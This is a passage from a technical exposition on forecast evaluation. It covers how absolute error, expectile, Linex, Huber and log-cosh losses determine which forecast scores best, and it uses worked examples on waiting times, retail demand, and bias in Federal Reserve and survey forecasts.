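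A histogram of all the outcomes together cannot show whether the condition holds. Sales pooled over large and small shops may be heavily skewed even though each shop's sales are symmetric around their own mean, in which case absolute error is safe. Conversely, if half the cases are skewed upwards and half downwards, the pooled errors can look symmetric even though the median differs from the mean in every case.

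Whether the mean and median are equal also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 on three quarters of days and 4 on the rest. A forecaster who knows which kind of day it is faces a symmetric distribution, so the mean and median are equal, but one who doesn't know faces a mixture with mean 1 and median 0.43. If the second forecaster reports the mean, her expected absolute error is 1.63, while a rival with no more information who always reports 0.43 has a lower expected error of 1.55.

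Absolute error causes another difficulty when forecasts have to add up. A retailer may want its store forecasts to sum to the forecast for the region, but medians generally don't sum to the median of the total, whereas means always sum to its mean. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) illustrates this with two skewed quantities, each with mean 2 and median 1.678, distributed like the total of two independent waits in the running example. The medians sum to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672 if the two are independent, 3.420 in an example with strong positive correlation and 3.828 in one with negative correlation. The mean of the total is 4 in all three cases. The commentary therefore accepts absolute error for forecasts that must add up only when the predictive distributions are symmetric.

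Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which the choice of error measure changed the average ranking of forecasting methods only slightly. That is plausible where distributions are nearly symmetric, since the mean and median forecasts are then close. But a ranking averaged over many series can hide large disagreements between error measures on particular types of series, such as demand that is usually zero.

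### Demand that is usually zero

Many products in a shop sell on fewer than half of all days. Their median daily demand is zero, so a forecast of zero every day has the lowest expected absolute error. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error on days without a sale and reduces it by the same amount on days with one, and there are more days without.

The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives three examples in which daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units. The median is zero in all three, as it is for any Poisson distribution with a mean below log 2 ≈ 0.693. The table adds the expected losses and the 75% quantile, which is the best stock level under the three-to-one costs above.

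| Mean demand | Days without demand | Absolute error, forecasting 0 | Absolute error, forecasting the mean | Squared error, forecasting 0 | Squared error, forecasting the mean | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.300 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.960 | 0.600 | 1 |

The third product sells about 219 units a year, but the forecast that wins under absolute error predicts zero sales. If the shop can restock every day, zero is the right amount of the slowest product to keep on the shelf. But treating that zero as an estimate of average demand and ordering a year's supply from it would be a mistake.

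Two popular variants have the same problem. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the mean absolute error by that of a simple benchmark on past data, and the weighted percentage error (wMAPE) divides the total absolute error by total demand. On any one series, each variant divides every forecaster's error by the same number, so the zero forecast still scores best. In *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, Stephan Kolassa calls the mean absolute error and both variants "inherently unsuitable for count data". That is right for slow sellers if the target is the mean, but too strong for counts in general, because the mean and median are close when a product sells hundreds of units a day.

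Absolute error can favor forecasts of zero in research as well as in shops. *Elucidate structure in intermittent demand series* (2020) discusses a 2008 study of aircraft spare parts in which a method that follows trends was more accurate than a variant of Croston's method, the standard approach for such series. The trend method can quickly drop to forecasts of zero when it detects a decline, and the study used absolute errors, which favor such forecasts.

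*Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting* goes further and argues that almost all known measures rank forecasters incorrectly on such series. It proposes measures that compare forecasts with the mean of the process that generates the demand. Nobody observes that mean in real data, but squared error can rank forecasts without it, as the previous section showed.

Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, advises anyone who reports absolute error to report the average error too, and to use squared error for point forecasts. He prefers forecasts of whole distributions, and illustrates why with two products that each sell 0.4 units a day on average and have a median of zero. Sales of one follow a Poisson distribution, and sales of the other follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation. Demand above 3 units is about 34 times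 as likely for the second product. To meet all demand on 99% of days, a shop needs 2 units of the first and 5 of the second. A forecast of the 99% quantile shows this difference, but a forecast of the mean or median does not.

### When the median is not unique

If daily demand for a product is Poisson with mean log 2, the product has no demand on half of all days. Every number from 0 to 1 is then a median, and all of them have the same expected absolute error, 0.693. In general, the α-quantiles of an outcome Y are all the numbers x for which P(Y < x) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ x). They form a single point or a closed interval. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, notes that an interval can arise when the density has two separate humps.

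For example, suppose the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with probability ½, and between 3 and 4 otherwise. Every forecast from 1 to 3 is then a median. Every loss in the Thomson–Saerens family gives these forecasts the same expected loss, because F(x) − ½ is zero throughout the interval. The definition of strict consistency allows for this by counting any number in the interval as a correct forecast. Many texts avoid the ambiguity by defining the quantile as the smallest eligible number, as *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles with the Extremal Consistent Loss Functions* (Yen and Yen, 2018) does. That convention makes 1 the only median in the example, but a forecast of 2.8 still has the same expected loss as a forecast of 1.

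Asking forecasters for the whole interval of quantiles does not work either. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) proves that no loss is strictly consistent for the full set, although many losses are strictly consistent for a single quantile in it.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If the lower range in the example has probability 0.51, the median is 0.98, and if it has probability 0.49, the median is 3.02. Two well-informed forecasters who differ by two percentage points can therefore report very different medians. The expected absolute errors of 1 and 3 differ by only 0.04 in either case, so an evaluator would need a great many outcomes to tell which forecaster is right. (Huber loss with a threshold of at least 1 has a single best forecast here, at or near 2.)

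## Asymmetric squared error and the expectiles it targets

Asymmetric squared error weights the squared error by τ when the forecast is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high, just as the quantile loss weights the absolute error. At τ = 0.7, a forecast that is too low is penalised 7/3 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The τ-expectile is the forecast that minimises the expected loss. Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, introduced expectiles for regression because they behave much like quantiles but are much simpler to calculate.

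### Distances instead of counts

The score is 2(1 − τ)(x − y) when the forecast is too high and −2τ(y − x) when it is too low. It averages zero when

τ E[max(Y − x, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(x − Y, 0)].

The average on the left is of the shortfall, which is how far the forecast falls below the outcome, and the average on the right is of the excess, which is how far the forecast lies above it. Each is counted as zero otherwise. As x rises, the average shortfall shrinks and the average excess grows, so there is exactly one solution whenever the outcome has a finite mean.

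At the solution, the excess is a share τ of the sum of the two distances. *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) uses this interpretation to describe an expectile as like a quantile, but based on distances instead of numbers of observations. For example, 70% of the outcomes lie below the 70% quantile, while outcomes below the 0.7-expectile account for 70% of the total distance between the outcomes and that expectile.

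For the waiting times, the shortfall is e⁻ˣ and the excess is x − 1 + e⁻ˣ. With τ = 0.7 the balance becomes

x = 1 + (4/3)e⁻ˣ,

which gives x ≈ 1.347. The shortfall there is 0.260 and the excess 0.607, and 0.7 × 0.260 = 0.3 × 0.607 = 0.182. The 70% quantile is lower, at 1.204. Taggart draws this balance for the same distribution. On a graph of the distribution function, the excess is the area under the curve to the left of the forecast, and the shortfall is the area between the curve and 1 to the right.

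| Level | Expectile | Quantile | Share of waits below the expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 0.357 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 1.347 | 1.204 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 2.040 | 2.303 | 87% |
| 0.99 | 3.621 | 4.605 | 97% |

At τ = 0.5 the weights cancel, so the expected excess must equal the expected shortfall, which is true only at the mean. At other levels, the expectile can lie above or below the quantile at the same level, so τ is not the probability that an outcome falls below the τ-expectile. For example, 74% of waits fall below the 0.7-expectile, but for a normal outcome the share would be 63%.

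The 0.3-expectile lies 0.277 below the mean and the 0.7-expectile 0.347 above it. For a symmetric outcome the two distances would be equal, so comparing them tests for symmetry. If the spread of an outcome is the same at all values of the predictors, regression lines for different expectiles are parallel. Powell and Newey used their estimates to test for both symmetry and constant spread.

An expectile can be calculated from data by repeated weighted averaging. For the five waits from the first section (0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.6), the calculation starts from their mean, 1. Giving weight 0.7 to the two waits above the mean and 0.3 to the three below yields an average of 1.313. Only the wait of 2.6 lies above 1.313, so the weight on 1.2 drops to 0.3 and the next average is 1.337. The weights then stay the same, so the calculation stops. Because the expectile is a weighted average, it is sensitive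 to extreme outcomes. If someone had typed 26 instead of 2.6, the expectile would be 9.96, while the 70% quantile would still be 1.2.

### All the losses that target an expectile

Gneiting proved that, under the smoothness conditions of Savage's theorem, a loss is consistent for the τ-expectile, relative to all distributions with a bounded range, if and only if it is

L(x, y) = w × (φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)), with w = τ when y > x and w = 1 − τ when y ≤ x,

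for some convex function φ. It is a Bregman loss with the two weights of the quantile loss. Choosing φ(z) = z² gives asymmetric squared error, and setting τ = 0.5 gives half a Bregman loss, whose target is the mean.

The score is φ″(x) × w × (x − y). As Osband's principle requires, the factor φ″(x) depends only on the forecast, so changing φ does not change the target. For example, the optimal forecast for the waiting times is also 1.347 under QLIKE with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Without the weights, QLIKE targets the mean.

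If φ is strictly convex, the loss is strictly consistent for every distribution under which Y and φ(Y) have finite means. Asymmetric squared error therefore needs a finite variance. If the variance may be infinite, an evaluator can use φ(z) = √(1 + z²), which requires only a finite mean because it grows no faster than the outcome itself.

### Expectiles in finance, and what they mean

Banks' usual measure of risk, Value at Risk, is a quantile, so it doesn't change if the losses beyond it become ten times larger. Expected shortfall does change, but no loss function elicits it on its own. Expectiles respond to the size of those losses and can be elicited on their own. Johanna Ziegel proved that they are the only elicitable risk measures that depend on the distribution alone and are "coherent", which requires, among other things, that a merged portfolio never be assigned more risk than the sum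 of its parts' risks.

*An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* credits Bellini and Di Bernardino with a financial interpretation of expectiles. If Y is an investment's profit, the balance above sets its gain-loss ratio, the expected gain above x divided by the expected loss below x, at (1 − τ)/τ. If a supervisor wants expected gains to be 99 times expected losses, then τ = 0.01, and a bank whose expectile is negative must add enough cash to bring it up to zero. For a normally distributed profit with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 million, that takes about 1.72 million, compared with a 1% Value at Risk of 2.33 million.

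The usual complaint about expectiles is that they are hard to explain. A board can understand an amount that losses will exceed on 1% of days, but an expectile is defined by a less familiar ratio of two averages, and the share of outcomes beyond it varies with the distribution.

Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger answered in 2016 with an investment decision. A company can pay a fixed cost c for a project with uncertain revenue Y. It pays tax at rate g on a profit and recovers a share l of a loss through tax relief. The project is worthwhile if

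(1 − g) E[max(Y − c, 0)] > (1 − l) E[max(c − Y, 0)].

Setting the two sides equal gives the expectile balance again, with τ = (1 − g)/((1 − g) + (1 − l)). The company should invest exactly when the cost is below the τ-expectile of the revenue.

Suppose revenue follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. With a 30% tax on profits and no relief for losses, τ is about 0.41 and the expectile is 0.875. A project that costs 0.9 would then lose money on average, although its expected revenue is 1, because the expected gain after tax is 0.285 and the expected loss is 0.307. If the company also recovered 30% of its losses, τ would be 0.5 and the highest acceptable cost would be the mean.

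The same decision explains why the loss is squared. Suppose many companies face projects of this kind, with evenly spread costs, and all follow a forecast x that falls below the outcome y. Each company with a cost c between x and y misses an after-tax profit of (1 − g)(y − c), and these missed profits add up to ½(1 − g)(y − x)². This explanation works well for anyone whose gains and losses have different tax rates. It is less useful to readers of weather forecasts, who have no such rates from which to derive τ.

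### Optimal bias

The waiting-time forecast of 1.347 is the best possible under its loss, yet it is too high by 0.347 on average. The balance implies, for any distribution,

E[x − Y] = (2τ − 1) E|x − Y|,

which here is 0.4 × 0.867. Unless τ = 0.5 or the forecaster is always exactly right, her errors should not average zero. Economists call the average error of such a forecast its optimal bias.

Linex loss, e^(a(y − x)) − a(y − x) − 1, has the same effect and simpler algebra. With a = 1, a forecast that is 2 too low has a loss of 4.39 and one that is 2 too high has a loss of 1.14, because the loss grows almost exponentially for low forecasts and almost linearly for high ones. The optimal forecast is (1/a) log E[eᵃʸ].

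Now let Y be normal with mean μ and variance σ². Inside the integral for E[eᵃʸ], the exponent is ay − (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Completing the square turns this into

aμ + a²σ²/2 − (y − μ − aσ²)²/(2σ²).

The last term belongs to a normal density with mean μ + aσ², which integrates to 1, so E[eᵃʸ] = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives the optimal forecast

x = μ + aσ²/2.

The bias grows with the variance, which is the central point of Christoffersen and Diebold's *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997). In Granger's earlier work on normal outcomes with constant variance, the optimal forecast was the mean plus a constant. Christoffersen and Diebold let the variance change over time, as it does for most financial series, so the amount added to the mean has to change with it. For outcomes that are not normal, that amount can also depend on skewness and other features of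 the distribution.

They compared the optimal forecast with the plain mean and with a forecast that always uses the correction for the long-run variance. The table applies their formulas with a = 1 and a long-run variance of 1, so the fixed correction is 0.5.

| Variance today | Expected loss, optimal forecast | Expected loss, mean plus 0.5 | Expected loss, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.187 | 0.133 |
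| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.649 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 3.982 | 6.389 |

In calm periods, the fixed correction is worse than no correction. A forecaster with an asymmetric loss therefore needs a volatility forecast even when she has to report only one number.

### Tests of rationality

Granger's warning about the usual tests of rationality, which assume squared error, applies widely. Timmermann and Patton (2004) showed in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts* that all the standard properties of optimal forecasts can fail under asymmetric loss, including the rule that errors vary more at longer horizons.

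Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) showed in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the usual test of rationality, a regression of forecast errors on variables known at the time of the forecast, omits a term when the forecaster's loss is asymmetric squared error. The term is (2τ − 1) times the absolute error, and the other coefficients, especially the constant, absorb its effect. A rational forecaster can therefore fail the test, and an irrational one can pass if her mistakes offset the bias that is optimal under her loss. The paper found that inefficiencies as large as 3.5 standard errors could be virtually undetectable for this reason.

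*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005) addresses this by estimating τ from the forecasts. With no other information, the estimate is the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high. Each additional variable the forecaster knew adds the condition that the scores, multiplied by that variable, must also average zero. The test rejects rationality when no single value of τ comes close to satisfying all the conditions.

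They applied the test to 108 members of the Philadelphia Fed's panel who had forecast American output growth for at least 20 quarters. Ninety had forecast too little growth on average. Depending on the variables included, they rejected the joint hypothesis of rationality and symmetric loss at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 forecasters. When they estimated τ instead of fixing it at 0.5, rejections fell to about the number expected by chance, for example 7 and 5 of the 108 with two of the sets of variables. Most estimates of τ lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the loss from forecasting too much growth is one and a half times the loss from forecasting too little by the same amount, which is not an extreme asymmetry.

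### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, applied the method to the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for its policy meetings. The staff forecast too little inflation from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and too much from then until the data end in 1998. Christina and David Romer had earlier found the forecasts unbiased, but the two biases cancelled in their sample, which ended in 1991.

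The working paper, Capistrán Carmona (2005), *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, estimates the later bias at about half a percentage point. It also reports that, for the current quarter, averaging the staff's forecast with the private consensus would have been more accurate under squared error than the staff's forecast alone. This suggests the staff did not use all the available information.

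Under asymmetric squared error, the estimate of τ since Volcker is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.05, so the loss weights forecasting too little inflation four times as heavily as forecasting too much by the same amount. Before Volcker the estimate is 0.25, which reverses the asymmetry, but it uses only 41 observations. With these weights the tests no longer rejected rationality, even when Capistrán added past errors, the private consensus and the disagreement among private forecasters.

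He explains the later bias as caution. A central bank that dislikes inflation above its target more than inflation below it will set interest rates so that expected inflation is somewhat under the target, as a margin of safety. If it also publishes a forecast equal to the target, the forecast will be too high on average. Under Linex loss the margin is aσ²/2, which anyone reading the forecasts as the staff's expected inflation would have to subtract.

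### Can a flexible loss excuse any bias?

For any constant bias, some τ makes the error look deliberate. That τ is the share of the absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high, which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster of the waiting times mistakenly adds 0.5 to the mean and always forecasts 1.5. That forecast is optimal under the loss with τ = 0.76.

The excuse is harder to sustain once the evaluator conditions on what the forecaster knew. If the earlier forecaster with a tip about short and long waits adds 0.5 to both of her forecasts, they become 0.807 and 2.193. Over all waits, her forecasts would be consistent with τ = 0.85. But τ would have to be 0.76 for the long waits, and no τ below 1 works for the short waits, because 0.807 exceeds every one of them. No single loss in this family fits both groups, so an evaluator with a large enough sample would detect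 the mistake.

Elliott and colleagues warn, however, that most individual survey forecasters provide too few quarters of data for the test to have much power, so a failure to reject is weak evidence of rationality. Capistrán found in a simulation that his version could detect irrational forecasts, but he too treats the short sample before Volcker with caution.

Enlarging the family of losses weakens the test further. *Testing forecast optimality under unknown loss* (2007) lets the loss depend on the outcome as well as on the error. The Federal Reserve's growth forecasts then look optimal under a loss that penalizes forecasts that are too high most heavily when growth is low. Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and Federal Reserve Forecasts*, instead let the losses on several variables interact. In the revised version, *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and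 State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, the unemployment forecasts and the pre-Volcker output forecasts are virtually symmetric. The asymmetry a researcher finds thus depends partly on the family of losses she starts with.

Skewed outcomes can also make loss look asymmetric when it isn't. Financial analysts tend to forecast earnings that are too high. Their loss may be asymmetric, or they may be minimising absolute error and so reporting medians, which lie above the mean when a few companies have very bad years. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* uses the theory of Linex loss to tell these explanations apart. Under Linex loss, forecasts are biased even when earnings are symmetric, and for normal outcomes the bias rises with their variance, as in the formula above.

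Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, looked for tests that don't assume a particular loss. If only the mean of the outcome changes over time, and the loss depends only on the error, the optimal forecast is always the mean plus the same constant. The average error then need not be zero, but nothing the forecaster knew should predict the errors. If the volatility changes too, a test is still possible if the loss only rescales when all errors double, as asymmetric squared error does. The optimal forecast is then the same quantile every time, so nothing the forecaster knew should predict whether the outcome will land below it. The evaluator can test this without knowing the quantile or the volatility.

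They applied the simpler test to the median inflation forecast from the Philadelphia panel between 1983 and 2003. The forecast was too high by 0.35 percentage points on average, far more than chance would explain, but its errors were not significantly correlated over time. The forecasts were therefore not optimal under squared error but could have been under some other loss.

This result also bears on Capistrán's explanation. Private forecasters don't set interest rates, but they also forecast too much inflation in the years after Volcker's appointment. A long fall in inflation that kept surprising everyone would explain both their bias and the Fed's. Capistrán argues that slow learning of this kind can hardly explain why the bias lasted so long or why it changed sign. The forecasts and outcomes alone can't show which explanation is right.

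Evidence about the forecasters' circumstances can help. The Livingston survey records where its respondents work, and Elliott and colleagues estimated τ for 6 academics, 12 industry economists and 15 bankers. The academics, who have the least reason to prefer one kind of error, had estimates closest to 0.5. The test rejected the joint hypothesis of symmetric loss and rationality for none of the academics, one of the industry economists and six of the bankers. The groups are very small, and Elliott and colleagues conclude that researchers should collect data on the losses caused by forecast errors of each sign and size.

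## Huber loss and log-cosh loss

With asymmetric squared error, as with ordinary squared error, one mistyped outcome can decide a comparison. Absolute error avoids this, but it ignores how far the outcomes lie from the forecast. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed the loss now named after him as a compromise, to estimate the centre of a normal distribution well when some of the data are contaminated. Log-cosh loss, a smooth relative of Huber loss, is now common in machine learning.

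### From quadratic to linear

Huber loss is a parabola for errors up to δ in size and a straight line beyond that. The two pieces have the same slope where they meet, so the join has no kink, and the score (the derivative of the loss) is the error capped at −δ and δ.

Because of the cap, moving a forecast from x₁ to x₂ changes the loss by at most δ|x₁ − x₂|, whatever the outcome. When the wait of 2.6 was mistyped as 26, the difference in squared error between the forecasts of 0.693 and 1 became about 14 times as large. Under Huber loss with δ = 1, the difference is 0.307 with or without the typo.

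The score of log-cosh levels off gradually, from 0.46 for an error of 0.5 to 0.76 for an error of 1 and 0.995 for an error of 3. Saleh and Saleh (2022), in *Statistical Properties of the log-cosh Loss Function Used in Machine Learning*, derive the loss by replacing the jump in the score of absolute error with the smooth curve tanh(x − y) and integrating, which gives log cosh(x − y).

The main reason modellers give for preferring log-cosh is that it is smooth. Some training methods set the step size by dividing the first derivative of the loss by the second. The second derivative of Huber loss drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold, so the division fails for large errors. The second derivative of log-cosh is always positive, but for large errors it is so small that the steps become far too long. At an error of 5 it is only 0.00018, and without a limit on step size the step would be about 5,500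 units long.

### The Huber mean

The optimal forecast under Huber loss is the Huber mean. Setting the average score to zero gives its balance equation:

E[min(max(Y − x, 0), δ)] = E[min(max(x − Y, 0), δ)].

As with the mean, this equation sets average shortfall equal to average excess, but it caps each outcome's shortfall or excess at δ. If F is the distribution function of Y, the equation also means that F averages one half over the interval from x − δ to x + δ, whereas the median requires F to equal one half at a single point.

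For the waiting times and a forecast x no larger than δ, the excess never reaches the cap, so its average is still x − 1 + e⁻ˣ. The capped shortfall averages e⁻ˣ − e^(−(x+δ)). Equating them gives

x = 1 − e^(−(x+δ)),

and with δ = 1 the solution is x ≈ 0.841. The term subtracted from 1 is the probability that a wait exceeds the forecast by more than δ. So the Huber mean falls short of the mean by 0.159 because 15.9% of waits are long enough to hit the cap.

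When δ is below about 0.8, the cap also affects the shortest waits, and the solution is x = log((e^δ − e^(−δ))/δ).

| Threshold δ | Huber mean of the waiting times |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.693 (median) |
| 0.1 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.734 |
| 1 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.948 |
| 4 | 0.993 |
| very large | 1 (mean) |

Taggart, Jack and colleagues (2020), in *Huber loss as a scoring function*, draw the same progression for the same distribution and call the Huber mean an intermediary between the median and the mean. The Huber mean approaches the median as δ goes to 0 and the mean as δ goes to infinity, but it does not always lie between them. Suppose Y is −1 with probability 0.4, 0 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 2.5 with probability 0.1. The mean and the median are both 0. With δ = 1 the Huber mean is −0.167, because the cap reduces 2.5 to 0.833 and leaves the other values unchanged.

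The Huber mean can also be an interval. In the earlier example where Y is equally likely to fall between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, a threshold of 0.5 makes every forecast from 1.5 to 2.5 optimal.

### All the losses that target the Huber mean

Taggart proved that the Huber mean is elicitable, under weak conditions on the class of distributions, and found all its consistent losses. Each comes from a convex function φ:

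- L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) + φ′(x)(x − y) when |x − y| ≤ δ,
- L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(y + δ) + δφ′(x) when x − y > δ,
- L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(y − δ) − δφ′(x) when x − y < −δ.

For errors up to δ, this is a Bregman loss. Its derivative with respect to the forecast x is φ″(x) times the error capped at ±δ, as Osband's principle requires, so beyond δ the loss changes with x as if the error were still δ in size. Choosing φ(z) = ½z² gives Huber loss.

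The classical Huber loss is the only member of the family, up to a constant multiple, that depends on the error alone. The proof is the same as the one for squared error among the Bregman losses, with the capped error in place of the error. It requires φ″ to be constant, so φ is quadratic.

Huber loss can be made asymmetric by weighting it by α when the forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. The target is then related to both the α-quantile and the α-expectile. *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* notes that the losses for the quantile and the expectile are edge cases of this family. Again, the target need not lie between the two. For the waiting times with α = 0.7 and δ = 1, the target is 1.161, while the quantile is 1.204 and the expectile is 1.347.

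### Choosing a threshold

Sometimes the decision that a forecast informs determines δ. Taggart, Jack and colleagues describe an ice-cream seller who has to decide whether to work at a stadium. Going costs him $120. He earns $40 for every degree by which the maximum temperature exceeds 17 °C, up to a limit of $240 set by the capacity of his cart. His net profit is therefore $40 times the difference between the temperature and 20 °C, with that difference capped at 3 degrees in either direction. He should go exactly when the average of the capped difference is positive, which is when the Huber mean with δ = 3 exceeds 20 °C. Here δ is his largest loss, $120, divided by the $40 he earns per degree.

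He could not rely on either the mean or the median to decide whether to go. If the forecast distribution is 21 °C with probability 0.6 and 10 °C with probability 0.4, the median is 21 °C, but going would lose him $24 on average. If it is 30 °C with probability 0.4 and 16 °C with probability 0.6, the mean is 21.6 °C, but going would again lose him $24 on average.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology had to assess competing temperature forecasts for a service with many kinds of users and no stated target. Michael Foley of the Bureau chose to score the forecasts with Huber loss, about four years before Taggart published his theory of it. The Bureau uses a threshold of 3 °C. Taggart, Jack and colleagues explain the appeal of Huber loss with short sequences of errors. The table shows root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error, which gives the same ranking), mean absolute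 error and average Huber loss.

| Errors (°C) | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Average Huber loss, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 22, 0 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 30.75 |
| 21, 5 | 15.3 | 13.0 | 34.5 |

Some forecast users prefer five errors of 1 degree to four perfect forecasts and one error of 5 degrees. Squared error gives the same ranking, but absolute error scores the two sets equally. These users also prefer errors of 22 and 0 degrees to errors of 21 and 5, presumably because a forecast that is 21 degrees out is already useless, so one more degree hardly matters. Here absolute error gives the same ranking and squared error reverses it. Huber loss matches both preferences.

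These preferences support a loss that changes from quadratic to linear, but they don't determine the threshold, because any threshold below 12.5 degrees gives the same two rankings. Three degrees is a reasonable threshold if most errors are smaller than that, and they seem to be. In a comparison for Sydney, the Bureau's own forecasts had an average Huber loss of 1.0, which is what an error of 1.4 degrees every day would produce.

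### The target of log-cosh

The zero-mean condition for log-cosh is E[tanh(x − Y)] = 0. For the waiting times, the substitution that gave the average score at the mean works for any forecast x. With w = eˣ, the average score is 1 − (2/w) arctan(w), so the optimal forecast satisfies

w = 2 arctan(w),

which gives w ≈ 2.331 and x ≈ 0.846. A scale h > 0 turns the loss into log cosh((x − y)/h) and plays the part of Huber's threshold. The optimal forecast is 0.768 for h = 0.5, 0.921 for h = 2 and 0.970 for h = 4.

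The log-cosh target appears to have no name in the literature. Saleh and Saleh describe log-cosh as tending to prefer solutions "in the vicinity of the median rather than the mean", but for the waiting times the target is almost exactly halfway between the two. *LogGENE* (Jeendgar, Devale and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of log-cosh to predict quantiles of gene expression. It treats the symmetric case as targeting the median, which is correct only in the limit of small h or for symmetric distributions. It also suggests an h of about 1 for behaviour like absolute error and about 0.7 for behaviour like squared error, which is the wrong way round, because a larger h makes the loss quadratic for more of the errors.

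*Generalized quantiles as risk measures* (Bellini, Klar and colleagues, 2014) covers the log-cosh target as one of many "generalized quantiles" that minimise an expected convex loss. Because log-cosh is strictly convex, the paper's results show that it has exactly one optimal forecast for each distribution, whereas Huber loss can have an interval of them. The target also lies within the range of possible outcomes, rises by c when every outcome rises by c, and never falls when every level becomes at least as likely to be exceeded.

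A more concrete description comes from research on quantile regression, where statisticians smooth the kink in the quantile loss by averaging it over random noise. *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2021) works out the result for several kinds of noise, and *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) gives the same formulas for uniform and logistic noise. Uniform noise yields a loss of Huber's type. If U is uniform between −δ and δ, then

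E|x − y − U| = (Huber loss)/δ + δ/2.

Huber loss is equivalent to absolute error averaged over noise U that is added to the outcome Y, where U is independent of Y and uniform on [−δ, δ]. If the forecast error is larger than δ, the noise can't move the outcome to the other side of the forecast, so the average absolute error is unchanged. If the error is smaller, it sometimes can, and the average is quadratic in the error. Minimising expected Huber loss is therefore the same as minimising expected absolute error against Y + U, so the Huber mean is the median of Y + U.

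For logistic noise with scale s, the smoothed loss at the median level is s log(2 cosh((x − y)/(2s))). With s = ½ this is half the log-cosh loss plus a constant, so the target of log-cosh is the median of the outcome after adding logistic noise with scale ½ (standard deviation about 0.91). Symmetric noise does not move the median of a symmetric distribution, so the target differs from the outcome's median only when the distribution is skewed.

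The derivation of the Huber family also works for log-cosh loss. Log-cosh is strictly consistent for its target among distributions with a finite mean, so the target is elicitable, and tanh(x − y) is an identification function for it. By Osband's principle, every smooth consistent loss for this target has derivative h(x) tanh(x − y) with respect to the forecast x, for some function h. If the loss depends only on the error x − y, h must be constant, so log-cosh is the only such loss up to scale and an added constant.

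Saleh and Saleh also show that minimising total log-cosh loss is maximum likelihood estimation for the density 1/(π cosh(y − θ)), which they call the Cosh distribution. Under this distribution, the resulting estimate of θ from n observations has a variance of about 2/n, nearly a fifth lower than the variance of about 2.47/n for the sample mean or the sample median. They show that the estimate is unbiased in large samples, but this relies on the symmetry of the Cosh distribution, so it doesn't imply that log-cosh gives unbiased estimates of the mean for skewed data.

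One of their examples has 25 numbers, of which 24 lie between −2.80 and 3.07 and the other is 20.50. The mean is 0.73, the median −0.23 and the log-cosh estimate −0.06. Dropping the 20.50 would lower the mean by 0.82 but the log-cosh estimate by only about 0.08.

### Changing the unit of measurement

Huber loss with δ = 1 has a different target when the evaluator records waits in minutes instead of hours, because the threshold is then one minute instead of one hour. The target of log-cosh loss also changes, because its formula has an implicit scale of 1. The table shows every optimal forecast converted back to hours.

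| Unit of the data | Huber loss, δ = 1 | Log-cosh |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Hours | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Days | 1.000 | 0.999 |

When errors are measured in minutes, nearly all of them are far beyond the threshold, so both losses behave like absolute error and target the median. Both target the mean when the unit is days, because nearly every error is then tiny. A data analyst who switches from hours to days for convenience therefore changes what the forecasters are asked to predict.

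*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) treats as natural the requirement that such a conversion leave the ranking of any two forecasts unchanged. Huber loss and log-cosh meet this requirement for shifts, such as from Celsius to kelvin, but not for rescaling. Bellini and colleagues proved that, among strictly convex and differentiable losses that depend only on the error, the target scales with the unit only if the loss is a power of the error, |x − y|^β with β > 1, possibly with different weights for positive and negative errors. Log-cosh is not a power, so no repair works for every distribution. Their theorem doesn't apply to Huber loss, which has straight sections, but the table settles that case.

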